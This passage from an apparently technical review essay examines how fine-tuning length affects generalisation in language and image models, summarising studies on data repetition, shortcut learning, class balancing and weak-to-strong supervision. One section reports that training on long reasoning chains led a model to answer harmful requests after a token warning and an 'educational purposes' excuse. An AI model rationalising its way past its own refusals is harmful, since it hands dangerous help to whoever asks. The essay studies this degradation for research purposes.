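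The pattern also appeared with programming problems as training examples and in some other model families, but recovery was not always complete. Granite-4.1-8B's science score fell from 31.6% to 9.6% and then rose to 50.2%, while its instruction-following score fell from 55.2% to 26.5% and recovered only to 42.3%.

### Repeating a small dataset

Eight epochs involve both more updates and more passes over each example. Ren and colleagues separated these two effects with their three runs of 640 updates each. The table adds their one-epoch run of 80 updates for comparison. AIME24 is a set of 30 competition maths problems.

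| Examples | Epochs | Updates | AIME24 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 8 | 640 | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| 2,500 | 8 | 640 | 61.7% | 51.7% | 59.9% | 63.4% |
| 20,000 | 1 | 640 | 48.0% | 45.4% | 46.8% | 59.8% |
| 20,000 | 1 | 80 | 44.3% | 42.2% | 44.6% | 54.3% |

Eight epochs on 2,500 examples beat one epoch on 20,000 by 13 points on science. Splitting a single epoch into eight times as many updates added only two to six points. Repetition seems to matter much more than the number of updates, although the first row shows that a larger dataset still helps when the number of epochs is fixed.

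Kopiczko and colleagues tested this trade-off much further. They fixed the budget at 51,200 updates and used a dataset of reasoning traces on mathematics, programming, instruction following and general conversation. The table gives average accuracy on GPQA and two years of AIME problems.

| Epochs | Examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
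| 2 | 25,600 | 22.6% | 18.9% | 16.2% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6% | 25.4% | 21.8% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 64 | 800 | 38.9% | 34.4% | 18.7% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

Training Olmo3-7B for 128 epochs on 400 examples beat training it for one epoch on 51,200 by 12 to 26 points, depending on the benchmark. Every run in the table has the same number of updates and the same learning-rate schedule, so neither can explain the difference. The researchers also gave each model the learning rate that worked best for one epoch of training, which should have favoured the single-epoch run.

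The advantage has limits. Olmo3-7B gained almost nothing after 16 epochs, and Qwen3-4B peaked at 29.1% with eight epochs and fell to 12.4% with 128. But the 128-epoch run used only a sixteenth as many distinct examples as the eight-epoch run, so its low score could be due to too much repetition, too little variety, or both.

The gains levelled off at about the time the models had memorised their training answers. After 16 epochs, Olmo3-7B's top prediction matched the next token of the training answers 98% of the time, compared with 76% after one epoch. Meanwhile, its loss on held-out reasoning traces rose substantially, which would normally indicate overfitting. Kopiczko and colleagues say they found no definitive causal mechanism and leave the explanation as an open problem.

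### How much of the gain is learning to finish

Kopiczko and colleagues allowed up to 30,000 tokens per answer and counted how many answers ended before that limit, since a model that doesn't stop reasoning gives no final answer. Across the three benchmarks, Olmo3-7B finished 24% of its answers after one epoch and 89% in the 32-epoch setting.

One can separate finishing from answering well, because

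accuracy = share of answers finished × accuracy among finished answers.

For Olmo3-7B on GPQA, an appendix gives both factors:

| Epochs | Examples | Answers finished | Correct among finished | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 30.8% | 43.0% | 13.3% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 61.6% | 45.7% | 28.2% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 98.6% | 40.6% | 40.0% |

(The paper's main results give somewhat lower overall scores for the same settings, including 34.0% for 16 epochs.)

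Overall accuracy tripled, but accuracy among finished answers did not improve. If the one-epoch model had finished 98.6% of its answers and stayed 43.0% accurate on them, it would have scored 42.4%, slightly more than the 16-epoch model. The whole gain on this benchmark could therefore come from the model learning to finish its answers.

That may understate what repetition taught the model. The one-epoch model probably finished more often on easier questions. If so, the 16-epoch model had to get better at the harder ones to keep the same accuracy across nearly all the questions. Checking this would require comparing the two models on the same questions, with an output limit high enough for both to finish.

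Repetition seems to help because of something about training repeatedly on the same reasoning leading to the same ending. The number of endings can't explain the benefit. Each training answer ends once, so one epoch on 51,200 examples and 32 epochs on 1,600 both train the model on 51,200 endings.

Another experiment suggests that the model learns something other than correct solutions. Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo3-7B for 16 epochs on reasoning traces that ended in a wrong answer. It scored 29.3% on GPQA, compared with 23.4% after training on traces that ended in a correct answer, and the two versions scored about the same on AIME. The wrong answers may have come from harder problems, which could make those traces more useful. Kopiczko and colleagues also suggest that fine-tuning may mostly bring out abilities the model acquired in pretraining.

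The gains in Ren and colleagues' study are harder to attribute to the model finishing more of its answers. The base model scored 41.8% on science questions, with answers averaging about 1,000 tokens. The limit was 32,768 tokens, so at most about 3% of those answers can have reached it. Learning the expected answer format explains only part of the rise to 63.3%, since a model trained on the same solutions with the chain of thought removed scored 48.3%.

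Changes in how often the model finished its answers may still explain part of the early fall and recovery. After 20 updates, science answers averaged 23,300 tokens, which suggests that many reached the length limit before they were complete. Ren and colleagues don't report how many did. Long answers weren't always wrong, though, since the model got 68% of MATH500 problems right at that point with answers averaging 22,700 tokens.

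### When more training does not bring recovery

Ren and colleagues also looked for the point where further training does harm, by doubling the run to 16 epochs and making the schedule progressively harsher.

| Epochs | Learning rate | AIME24 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Peak 5 × 10⁻⁵, cosine | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| 16 | Peak 5 × 10⁻⁵, cosine | 68.7% | 58.0% | 63.3% | 65.6% |
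| 16 | 5 × 10⁻⁵, constant | 64.7% | 54.7% | 62.3% | 60.9% |
| 16 | 10⁻⁴, constant | 37.0% | 30.9% | 49.7% | 49.5% |

Doubling the number of epochs made little difference under the original schedule. With a constant learning rate twice as high, scores fell broadly. In that run, all four scores peaked after about four epochs, when the model got 58.1% on science and 51.3% on programming. By the end, the model was worse than the base model at programming and instruction following.

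The decline was also erratic. After 12 epochs, the model scored 42.3% on science and its answers averaged 23,700 tokens, so the early problem with very long answers had apparently returned. Two epochs later, it scored 57.2% with answers less than half as long. This was a single run, so the exact timing of these swings means little.

Poor data can also prevent recovery. Ren and colleagues replaced the model-written responses to the same mathematics problems with short human-written solutions of mixed quality, some of which skipped steps. After eight epochs, Qwen3-14B had fallen from 37.5% to 20.4% on programming and from 64.2% to 52.8% on instruction following, and it did slightly worse on MATH500. The model trained on the Qwen3-32B solutions without their chain of thought improved on all three. The researchers attribute the difference to quality, but the two sets of solutions also differ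 in style and authorship.

The subject matter of the training examples may be less important than the reasoning in them. In another experiment, the examples came from Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. These examples contained a lot of trial and error but almost no mathematical knowledge. Qwen3-14B still improved on science, from 41.8% to 53.0%, and on programming, from 37.5% to 43.8%.

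The weakest model in the same family gained much less. Qwen3-1.7B fell from 58.9% to 56.2% on MATH500 and from 14.3% to 9.4% on science. Guessing would give 25% on the science questions, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer. Its science answers averaged 28,200 tokens at the end of training, close to the length limit. When the researchers trained it on the same solutions without the chain of thought, its answers averaged 1,800 tokens and its science score was 27.1%. Ren and colleagues report that this model improved only marginally or got worse on all benchmarks, but their appendix shows an improvement from 22.0% to 33.7% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

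The small model and the 14-billion-parameter model were compared on how well they predicted the same training answers, to see what the small model had failed to learn. The larger model's advantage was most common on words such as "therefore", "alternatively" and "wait", where the reasoning draws a conclusion or changes direction. This comparison used only 11 long answers.

Size isn't the only thing that matters, however. InternLM2.5-20B has more parameters than Qwen3-14B but was much worse at mathematics before fine-tuning. Training on Countdown raised its MATH500 score by less than one point, compared with almost 14 points for Qwen3-14B. No model in the study had more than 27 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the largest current models.

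Even when every answer is correct and the student model is capable, more training may not make up for the choice of data. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, collected solutions to the same 500,000 or so mathematics problems from two teacher models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. They kept only correct solutions and trained four student models on each set. The students' average scores on five mathematics benchmarks were:

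| Student | Taught by DeepSeek-R1 | Taught by gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5% | 76.3% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 29.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4% | 62.7% |

The students fitted DeepSeek-R1's answers much better, with a final training loss of 0.2 to 0.3 compared with about 0.6, but learned less from them. Li and colleagues tripled training for two of the students from 1,500 to 4,500 steps, by which point scores had levelled off, but the gap remained. Allowing answers of up to 96,000 tokens didn't close it for the three students they could test this way, so the limit on answer length doesn't fully explain the gap.

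The proposed explanation is that DeepSeek-R1 often branches to a new idea before finishing the last one, and students trained on its solutions copy this habit. Two experiments support this. Randomly deleting reasoning steps from the training data severely reduced the performance of gpt-oss-120b's students but hardly affected DeepSeek-R1's, whose data apparently contained many steps that contributed little. Removing the DeepSeek-R1 solutions that branched most often raised students' scores by 3.6 points on average, even though it left less training data. Longer training on the full dataset does not discourage branching, because it is part of the text the students learn to reproduce.

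### Better reasoning and weaker refusals

Fine-tuning on long chains of thought can also make a model less safe. Ren and colleagues gave their models 300 harmful requests and used GPT-4.1 to judge how fully each answer complied. The Qwen3-14B base model complied fully with 20.0% of the requests. This rose to 53.7% after eight epochs of training on mathematics with long chains of thought, but only to 23.3% after the same training without them.

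The fine-tuned model's responses often started with a warning, then gave a reason for answering anyway, for example that the request was for educational purposes. Ren and colleagues searched for phrases of this kind and found the pattern in 6.3% of the base model's responses and 67.3% of the fine-tuned model's. Across checkpoints, its frequency had a correlation of 0.98 with the share of harmful requests answered.

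The two training sets had the same questions and final solutions, so the chains of thought very likely caused the extra harm. The experiment doesn't show what in them was responsible. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model learned to persist through obstacles and came to treat its own refusal as one. The phrase counts fit that idea, but longer reasoning leaves more room for such phrases, which could also explain the counts.

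Unlike the reasoning scores, safety did not recover with further training. The final compliance rate was higher than the 44.8% average over all checkpoints. Because the study used base models, it doesn't show how much safety training would have prevented or reversed the loss.

### The dispute over memorisation

Ren and colleagues were responding to a common view named after a paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model produces its own attempts, and training strengthens those that earn a high reward.

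In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) summarise the original finding that models trained with SFT did well on familiar problems but often failed when the instructions or images changed, while models then trained with RL coped better. Lin and colleagues repeated the SFT experiments on two tasks. One was an arithmetic card game in which the player combines four values to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings always counted as 10 in training, but the test instructions gave them a different value, such as 5. The other was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The models learned to answer with "up", "down", "left" and "right", but some test instructions asked for numbers instead.

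As training continued, accuracy under the new instructions usually rose briefly and then fell to nearly zero. To find out why, Lin and colleagues showed the models the new instructions but marked their answers by the old rules. In most cases the models scored about as well as on ordinary test problems, which showed that they could still solve the problems but were ignoring the new instructions.

Assuming that a king is worth 10 is a shortcut because it gives the right answer on every training example but fails when the rules change. The core feature is the value stated in the instructions. The training data contained no counterexamples, so longer training made the problem worse, as it does in the two-weight model when every example supports the shortcut.

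Lin and colleagues then added what amount to counterexamples. For Sokoban, they replaced the four directions with random words in each training example and defined those words in the instructions. For the card game, they varied the values of the face cards. The models did much better under instructions they hadn't seen before, kept most of their accuracy on ordinary problems, and no longer succeeded when scored by the old rules.

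Models trained only on answers did badly on harder problems, such as larger puzzles or five cards instead of four, and adding chains of thought helped considerably. With this and the earlier change, SFT matched or beat RL on these tasks. But the result still depended on RL, because the chains of thought came from a model that Lin and colleagues had first trained on each task with RL.

These two replies to Chu and colleagues explain SFT's failure to generalise differently. Ren and colleagues argue that some studies stopped training too early to see SFT generalise. But in the experiments that Lin and colleagues repeated, stopping earlier would often have given a better result, and only changing the data solved the problem. Whether longer training helps therefore depends on whether the training data discourage the behaviour that fails. Ren and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Hou and colleagues,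 which found that the source and composition of the SFT data can change the measured gap between SFT and RL.

In their own comparison, Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on the same problems with either SFT or a common form of RL, using the same number of updates. SFT reached 63.3% on science, and the better of two RL versions reached 51.2%. They caution that this doesn't show a general advantage for SFT, since they didn't match the total computation and RL is sensitive to the reward definition. SFT also had the benefit of solutions written by a larger model, while the RL model learned from its own attempts.

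### Whether early verbosity is a shortcut

The very long answers early in training look like another shortcut, in that the model picks up the style of careful reasoning before it can reason carefully. Luo and colleagues (2025) make this argument directly in *Through the Valley*. According to Ren and colleagues, Luo and colleagues found that training on a small number of long chains of thought made answers to mathematics problems longer and less accurate, and that adding more data restored accuracy, especially in larger models. They varied the amount of data instead of the number of passes and started from models that could already follow instructions.

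Ren and colleagues looked for similar evidence by counting phrases in their model's answers. Phrases that signal a correction, such as "wait" and "try again", were almost absent from the base model's answers. After 40 updates, they occurred about 26 times per thousand tokens in wrong answers to science questions. By the end of training, the rate had fallen to 10, while accuracy had risen from about 40% to 63%. On one geometry problem, the early model repeatedly wrote that it was stuck but never switched to a simpler method, and ran out of tokens. The final model made an arithmetic error on the same problem, then corrected it.

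These findings show that the model learned the style of the reasoning examples before it learned the skill. They don't establish that the early style was a shortcut in this literature's sense. A model that relies on a shortcut should keep its in-distribution accuracy high, as the models that learned word overlap did. This model was training on mathematics, yet its MATH500 score fell from 77.8% to 68.2% in the first 20 updates.

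The case for calling continuing by default a shortcut is stronger because the model is trained to predict the next token. In an answer of 8,000 tokens, continuing is the right choice 7,999 times. If the model gives the ending a probability of only 0.01, that mistake adds less than 0.001 to the average loss per token. A model could also learn to write "wait" in contexts where the word often appears in the training text, without checking whether the previous step was wrong. The word's usual context would then be the shortcut, and the presence of an error would be the core feature.

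Another possible explanation is that the model is trained to continue its teacher's text, which is correct or at least coherent, but has to continue its own text when it answers a question. That text may already contain mistakes, so a model that has only partly learned to reason could lose track of its reasoning and keep writing, without relying on any particular misleading feature.

Distinguishing these explanations would require counterexamples, such as pairs of reasoning traces with identical wording up to a step that is wrong in one and right in the other. If early models wrote "wait" equally often after both steps and later models wrote it mainly after the wrong one, that would be good evidence that the core feature had replaced a shortcut. Counting words in finished answers can't provide this evidence, because a confused model and a model following a shortcut could produce the same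 counts.

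## When longer training makes generalisation worse

Further training moves a network towards whatever lowers its training loss, which isn't always the core feature. Generalisation suffers if the data contain no counterexamples to the shortcut, or if the network trains on the same few so often that it memorises them. It can also suffer when fitting a narrow dataset damages useful features from pretraining, or when the labels are wrong. The training loss falls in all these cases, and a remedy for one cause can fail for another.

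### Too few counterexamples

In the two-weight model and in Lin and colleagues' card game, training without counterexamples strengthened a shortcut that the network already used. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines a network that had partly learned to ignore a shortcut before the shortcut became reliable.

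The researchers laid a faint texture over each image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each class had its own texture, and the researchers varied the match rate, the probability that an image carried the texture of its own class. The texture provides no information about the label at a match rate of 10% and fully identifies it at 100%.

They trained two convolutional networks at various match rates, then fine-tuned them for up to 48 epochs on data in which the texture was a strong clue. The table shows conflict accuracy, which is challenge-set accuracy on images whose object and texture belong to different classes.

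| Match rate in early training | Before fine-tuning | After 1 epoch | After 48 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |
| 25% | 24.3% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| 50% | 15.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| 75% | 8.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A single epoch removed most of the benefit of the early training. In the first row, the share of conflict images that the networks assigned to the texture's class rose from 6.8% to 82.7%, and it reached 100% by 48 epochs. In-distribution accuracy also came close to 100%, so the run would have looked successful on an ordinary test.

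The networks recognised the objects poorly before fine-tuning, and a better-trained network might take longer to switch to the texture. In a similar experiment with textured handwritten digits, a small attention-based network still scored 95.4% on conflict images after one epoch of fine-tuning, and a small convolutional network scored 63.3%. Both had first trained at a match rate of 25%. Park and colleagues also don't specify how reliable the texture was during fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show how scarce counterexamples must be for networks to switch.

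Another of their experiments suggests what would reverse it. They took seven fixed representations of the images, most of them from pretrained networks, and trained only a simple classifier on top. The last column of the table gives the information that the texture carries about the label, which for ten classes and a match rate of *p* is

*I* = log₂10 + *p* log₂*p* + (1 − *p*) log₂[(1 − *p*)/9].

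| Match rate | In-distribution accuracy | Conflict accuracy | Information in the texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57.9% | 56.9% | 0 bits |
| 25% | 72.0% | 55.2% | 0.13 bits |
| 50% | 84.0% | 50.8% | 0.74 bits |
| 75% | 91.3% | 44.9% | 1.72 bits |
| 100% | 100.0% | 11.4% | 3.32 bits |

Raising the match rate from 10% to 75% lowered conflict accuracy by only 12 points, although the texture then provided about half of the information needed to identify the class. Raising it from 75% to 100%, which removed the remaining counterexamples, lowered accuracy by another 33 points. Keeping some counterexamples in the fine-tuning data should therefore help a great deal. The researchers draw the same conclusion, but they didn't test it by fine-tuning whole networks on data with a less reliable texture.

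Making the task harder does not have the same effect as adding counterexamples. When the researchers degraded the images but left the texture perfectly predictive, conflict accuracy was only 5.6%. One pretrained network had almost the same in-distribution accuracy with degraded images (89.1%) as with clear images and a match rate of 50% (89.4%), but its conflict accuracy was 3.7% with the degraded images and 72.5% with the clear ones.

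These experiments also show that freezing a network's features doesn't prevent shortcut learning, since the classifier on top can learn the shortcut by itself. But freezing did help in a medical study, *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2020), which trained networks to diagnose heart failure using X-rays from 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure. The researchers selected the training data so that being over 63 was a misleading sign of heart failure. A network trained in the standard way reached an AUC of only 0.66 on test patients without this skew.

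The researchers then trained a network to diagnose pneumonia on data without the skew, froze everything except its last layer, and fitted that layer to the skewed heart failure data. The AUC rose to 0.84. The size of the gain is uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from 0.54 to 0.77 for the earlier result and from 0.73 to 0.92 for this one.

The frozen features in the two studies contained different information. Learning to recognise pneumonia depended little on representing age, and Jabbour and colleagues expected this to remove the shortcut. The general-purpose features in the texture experiments made the texture easy to detect. Freezing probably protects a network only if the frozen features make the shortcut hard to use.

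Jabbour and colleagues mainly compare two training methods, not two training lengths. Their comparison shows how skewed data can mislead a network, but the evidence that more epochs make this worse comes from the texture experiments.

### Counterexamples that the network sees too often

One way to deal with rare counterexamples is to show them to the network more often. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) found in *The Group Robustness is in the Details* that a common version of this approach can stop working as training continues.

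Class balancing gives each label equal influence on training. It doesn't require anyone to identify the shortcut, yet it often increases the influence of counterexamples because many of them have the rarer label. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which gender is a shortcut for hair colour, 24,267 of the 162,770 training images show blond people, and only 1,387 of those show men.

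One can balance the two classes by drawing blond images more often (upsampling), weighting their loss more heavily (upweighting), or discarding non-blond images until the classes are the same size (subsetting). LaBonte and colleagues compared these methods using a pretrained image network on CelebA and BERT on CivilComments. The CivilComments task is to detect toxic online comments, and the shortcut is whether a comment mentions a group such as women or Muslims.

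With upsampling and upweighting, worst-group accuracy collapsed during training on both datasets and could end up no better than without any balancing. Subsetting avoided the collapse. The runs were long, with about three times the usual number of updates on CelebA, to test what happens when a network fits its training data almost completely.

They believe that the network overfits the rarest group within the rarer class, which in CelebA is blond men. If each epoch draws as many images as the dataset contains, then over 20 epochs upsampling shows each blond image about 67 times and each non-blond image about 12 times. Subsetting shows every remaining image equally often. Blond men make up about 2.9% of an average batch under both methods, so their share of the batches can't explain why only upsampling fails. Memorisation could explain the failure, because under geometric skew extra copies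 of a counterexample stop helping once the network has fitted it.

An earlier study provides more direct evidence. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, trained networks with class-balanced batches and then retrained only the last layer, again with balanced classes. They used either the same training examples or a small set that the network had never seen. Worst-group accuracy was:

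| Training | CelebA | CivilComments | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 66.3% | 60.2% | 67.4% |
| Last layer retrained on the same examples | 66.9% | 61.9% | 67.0% |
| Last layer retrained on unseen examples | 73.0% | 77.9% | 63.0% |

On CivilComments, the network's features were already good enough to support much better performance, but retraining on familiar comments didn't achieve it, probably because the network had already fitted those comments and they no longer revealed its mistakes. The bottom row reports the best of four data splits, which inflates the result somewhat, but probably not by 16 points. On MNLI, setting examples aside made performance worse, and the researchers suspect that the network needed all the available data.

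In a follow-up study, *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) attribute most of the benefit of such retraining to better balance between rare and common groups. They varied the ratio of these groups in both stages of training. Retraining the last layer on unseen data clearly helped only when those data were better balanced than the original training set.

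The 2023 results also support the view that balance matters, since retraining on a different set of unseen comments gave 80.4% with balanced classes and 57.6% without. But balance alone can't explain the results on CivilComments, because retraining on the familiar comments with balanced classes gained less than two points. On this dataset, the last layer seems to have needed data that were both balanced and new.

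Hill and colleagues also looked for neural collapse, in which the internal representations of all training examples in a class become nearly identical. If collapse occurred, a network's features would behave very differently on training examples and unseen ones. They found no strong evidence of collapse, even after training for more than three times the usual number of steps. The effect of memorisation on these networks is therefore harder to detect than neural collapse would be.

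When the shortcut is known, developers can balance the groups directly. On CelebA, this means sampling each image of a blond man about 29 times per epoch and each image of a non-blond woman about once every two epochs. Hill and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy still fell sharply with upsampling and upweighting on CelebA and CivilComments, and with upweighting on MNLI. Average accuracy varied much less between methods, so monitoring it would have revealed little of this drop.

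The falling accuracy also undermines methods that use a network's early mistakes to find counterexamples. One such method, Just Train Twice, assumes that a network relies on the shortcut more in early training than later. If worst-group accuracy falls during training, the early network may be less biased than the later one.

LaBonte and colleagues found that well-timed early stopping appeared to prevent the collapse. Subsetting is another remedy, but it can discard counterexamples from the larger class. In Waterbirds, an image dataset in which the background is a shortcut for the type of bird, the larger class is land birds. Only 184 of them appear over water, and subsetting would leave about 56 of these. The researchers therefore suggest discarding some of the larger class and then upsampling the smaller one. The best version of this combination reached 81.1% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds,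 compared with 79.9% for upsampling alone. On CelebA, subsetting remained the best method, at 74.1%.

These results are compatible with earlier praise for balancing. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) reported in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* that simple balancing matched the best specialised methods. But LaBonte and colleagues say the earlier researchers got good results from upsampling by tuning their settings extensively using group labels. Idrissi and colleagues say that group labels matter most for choosing between models and less for training them.

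### Losing useful features from pretraining

Fine-tuning can also harm generalisation when the labels are correct and the data contain no obvious shortcut. A pretrained model has features that work for many kinds of input, but the training loss on a narrow dataset depends on only some of them. Fine-tuning can therefore degrade the others without increasing the loss.

Across many image models, accuracy on shifted test data tends to follow a straight line when plotted against in-distribution accuracy. Effective robustness is how far a model lies above that line. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) similarly found that models pretrained on large datasets had effective robustness partway through fine-tuning but lost it by the time training converged.

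Losing effective robustness doesn't necessarily mean losing accuracy. Suppose the line predicts 50% accuracy on shifted data for a model with 70% in-distribution accuracy, and 68% for a model with 88%. A model that starts at 58% on the shifted data and ends exactly on the line at 68% has lost an eight-point advantage while becoming ten points more accurate. (These figures are invented.)

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) proposed a mechanism in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. They compared full fine-tuning with training only a new last layer, called the head. Averaged over ten datasets, full fine-tuning was 2 points more accurate in-distribution but 7 points less accurate on shifted data.

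A very small network shows how this can happen. Its output is *v*(*b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂), where *b*₁ and *b*₂ are pretrained weights and *v* is a new head. The correct output is always *x*₁ + *x*₂. Pretraining has set *b*₁ and *b*₂ to 1, which is ideal, and *v* starts at 0. Every fine-tuning example has *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0, so the target is 1.

If only the head changes, *v* rises to 1 and the network is right on every input. If all the weights change, gradient descent on the squared error with small steps keeps *b*₁² − *v*² equal to 1. Training stops when *vb*₁ = 1, at *b*₁ = 1.27 and *v* = 0.79. *b*₂ stays at 1 because no training example involves *x*₂. On a new example with *x*₁ = 0 and *x*₂ = 1, the output is 0.79 instead of 1, because *v* has adjusted to the larger *b*₁ and is too small for the unchanged *b*₂.

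The example shows why full fine-tuning can end at a worse solution, but not why performance would peak and then decline, because the output on the new example moves steadily towards 1 without reaching it. A decline appears if fitting the training data also requires something that the new examples don't. Suppose the target is 2 on the fine-tuning examples but still 1 on the new one. The output on the new example then rises from 0, passes through 1 and ends at 1.25. It matches its target when the output on the training examples has reached only 1.41, and every later update makes it worse.

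In this second version, freezing the pretrained weights would make the error on the new example even larger, because *v* would then rise to 2. Kumar and colleagues propose training the head first and then the whole network. In the first version of the example, training the head removes all the error, so the pretrained weights never change. On their ten datasets, this method was on average 10 points more accurate on shifted data than ordinary full fine-tuning.

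More recent evidence of an early peak comes from language models. *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* connected language models to networks that encode biological data, then fine-tuned them for 1 to 32 epochs. One task was to work out how a genetic variant leads to a disease. The out-of-domain questions involved molecular networks absent from training.

With Qwen3-1.7B, in-domain accuracy on this task rose from about 68% after one epoch to 90% after 16. Out-of-domain accuracy peaked at about 73% after two to four epochs and fell back to about 68% by epoch 32. In another task, models chose the most promising drug target from five candidates, with one disease held out for testing. Qwen3-4B's in-domain accuracy rose from about 78% to 91% over 16 epochs, but its out-of-domain accuracy peaked at around four epochs. The researchers report that out-of-domain accuracy fell by about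 18 points from its peak in these drug target experiments.

They describe the decline as over-specialisation, which could mean a loss of pretrained features, increasing reliance on shortcuts, or both. They scored only final answers and acknowledge that they can't fully separate biological reasoning from shortcuts. There is some evidence that pretrained knowledge matters: when they gave Qwen3-1.7B additional pretraining on general biological text, its out-of-domain accuracy after fine-tuning on the genetic task was about 20 points higher. This shows that additional pretraining helps, but not that fine-tuning erodes pretrained knowledge.

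These results seem to contradict those of Ren and colleagues, whose models kept improving on science questions through eight epochs of training on mathematics. The biology researchers suggest that unfamiliar problems in mathematics and programming often have the same structure as the training problems, while unfamiliar diseases and species may involve different mechanisms. Their explanation is plausible but untested, because the two studies also differ in their models and training data.

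The biology study also reports that adding data improved generalisation more reliably than adding epochs. In one-epoch training on a protein task, increasing the number of examples from 4,000 to 20,000 raised the smaller model's out-of-domain score from 0.11 to 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the larger dataset also meant five times as much training, so this result doesn't conflict with Kopiczko and colleagues' finding that repetition can beat new data under a fixed update budget.

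The remedy with the best results was brief supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. The researchers divided eight epochs between the two. On the genetic task, Qwen3-1.7B reached about 71% out-of-domain accuracy with supervised fine-tuning alone and about 78% with the best mixtures, which included only a little supervised fine-tuning. The mixtures also used more computation, because the model has to generate several answers to each question in an epoch of reinforcement learning.

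### Learning a supervisor's mistakes

In the cases so far, the training labels were mostly right. When the labels come from a less capable model, the student can at first be more accurate than that model, but with longer training it can learn to reproduce the model's errors.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They fine-tuned large language models on labels from much smaller ones, as a stand-in for a future in which people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They measured success by the performance gap recovered,

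PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy),

where the ceiling is the student's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

The students consistently beat their supervisors. But on one task, predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, students much larger than their supervisors could reach their best accuracy partway through training and then get worse. This happened within a single epoch, so the decline wasn't simply a result of memorising repeated labels.

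The two-weight model can explain both the initial success and the later decline if we exchange the roles of its features. The larger feature now stands for the student's own understanding of the task, which agrees with the supervisor's label on 95% of examples and is right on all of them. The smaller feature stands for whatever determines the supervisor's label, including its mistakes. The equations are the same as before, and so are the numbers:

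| Time | Probability of the true answer where the supervisor is wrong | Agreement with the supervisor | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 95% | 100% |
| 5 | 85% | 95% | 100% |
| 100 | 12% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 100% | 95% |

The student first uses what it has already learned because that is the easiest way to fit most of the labels. The supervisor's errors then account for most of the remaining loss, and at about time 23 the student begins to copy them. In the original model, the same late change was an improvement because the rare examples had the right labels.

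Held-out examples don't reveal the decline if the supervisor labels them too, because the student's agreement with the supervisor keeps rising as its accuracy falls. The decline depends on the supervisor's mistakes being predictable. If the mistakes were random, the student could reproduce them only by memorising individual examples, which would do less harm to its accuracy on new ones.

Theory also suggests that early stopping can be essential. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) studied networks with one hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained. They proved that a wide student can outperform the narrow teacher that labels all its data, and explained how early stopping makes this possible. The effect therefore doesn't require a large pretrained language model.

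Changing the loss is another way to protect the student. Burns and colleagues added a term that rewards it for confidence in its own current answer:

loss = (1 − *α*) × cross-entropy with the supervisor's label + *α* × cross-entropy with the student's own answer.

When the student and supervisor disagree on a question with two possible answers, this loss is lowest if the student gives its own answer a probability of *α*. If *α* is 0.75, the student can keep 75% confidence in its answer, and training doesn't push it further towards the supervisor's. With this method, a GPT-4 student trained by a GPT-2-level supervisor came close to GPT-3.5's performance on language tasks. But the extra term also makes the student's own mistakes harder to correct.

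Kopiczko and colleagues' experiment with wrong final answers showed that wrong labels don't always do harm. Their model could still learn from the reasoning, whereas a model trained on a classification task has only the label to learn from.

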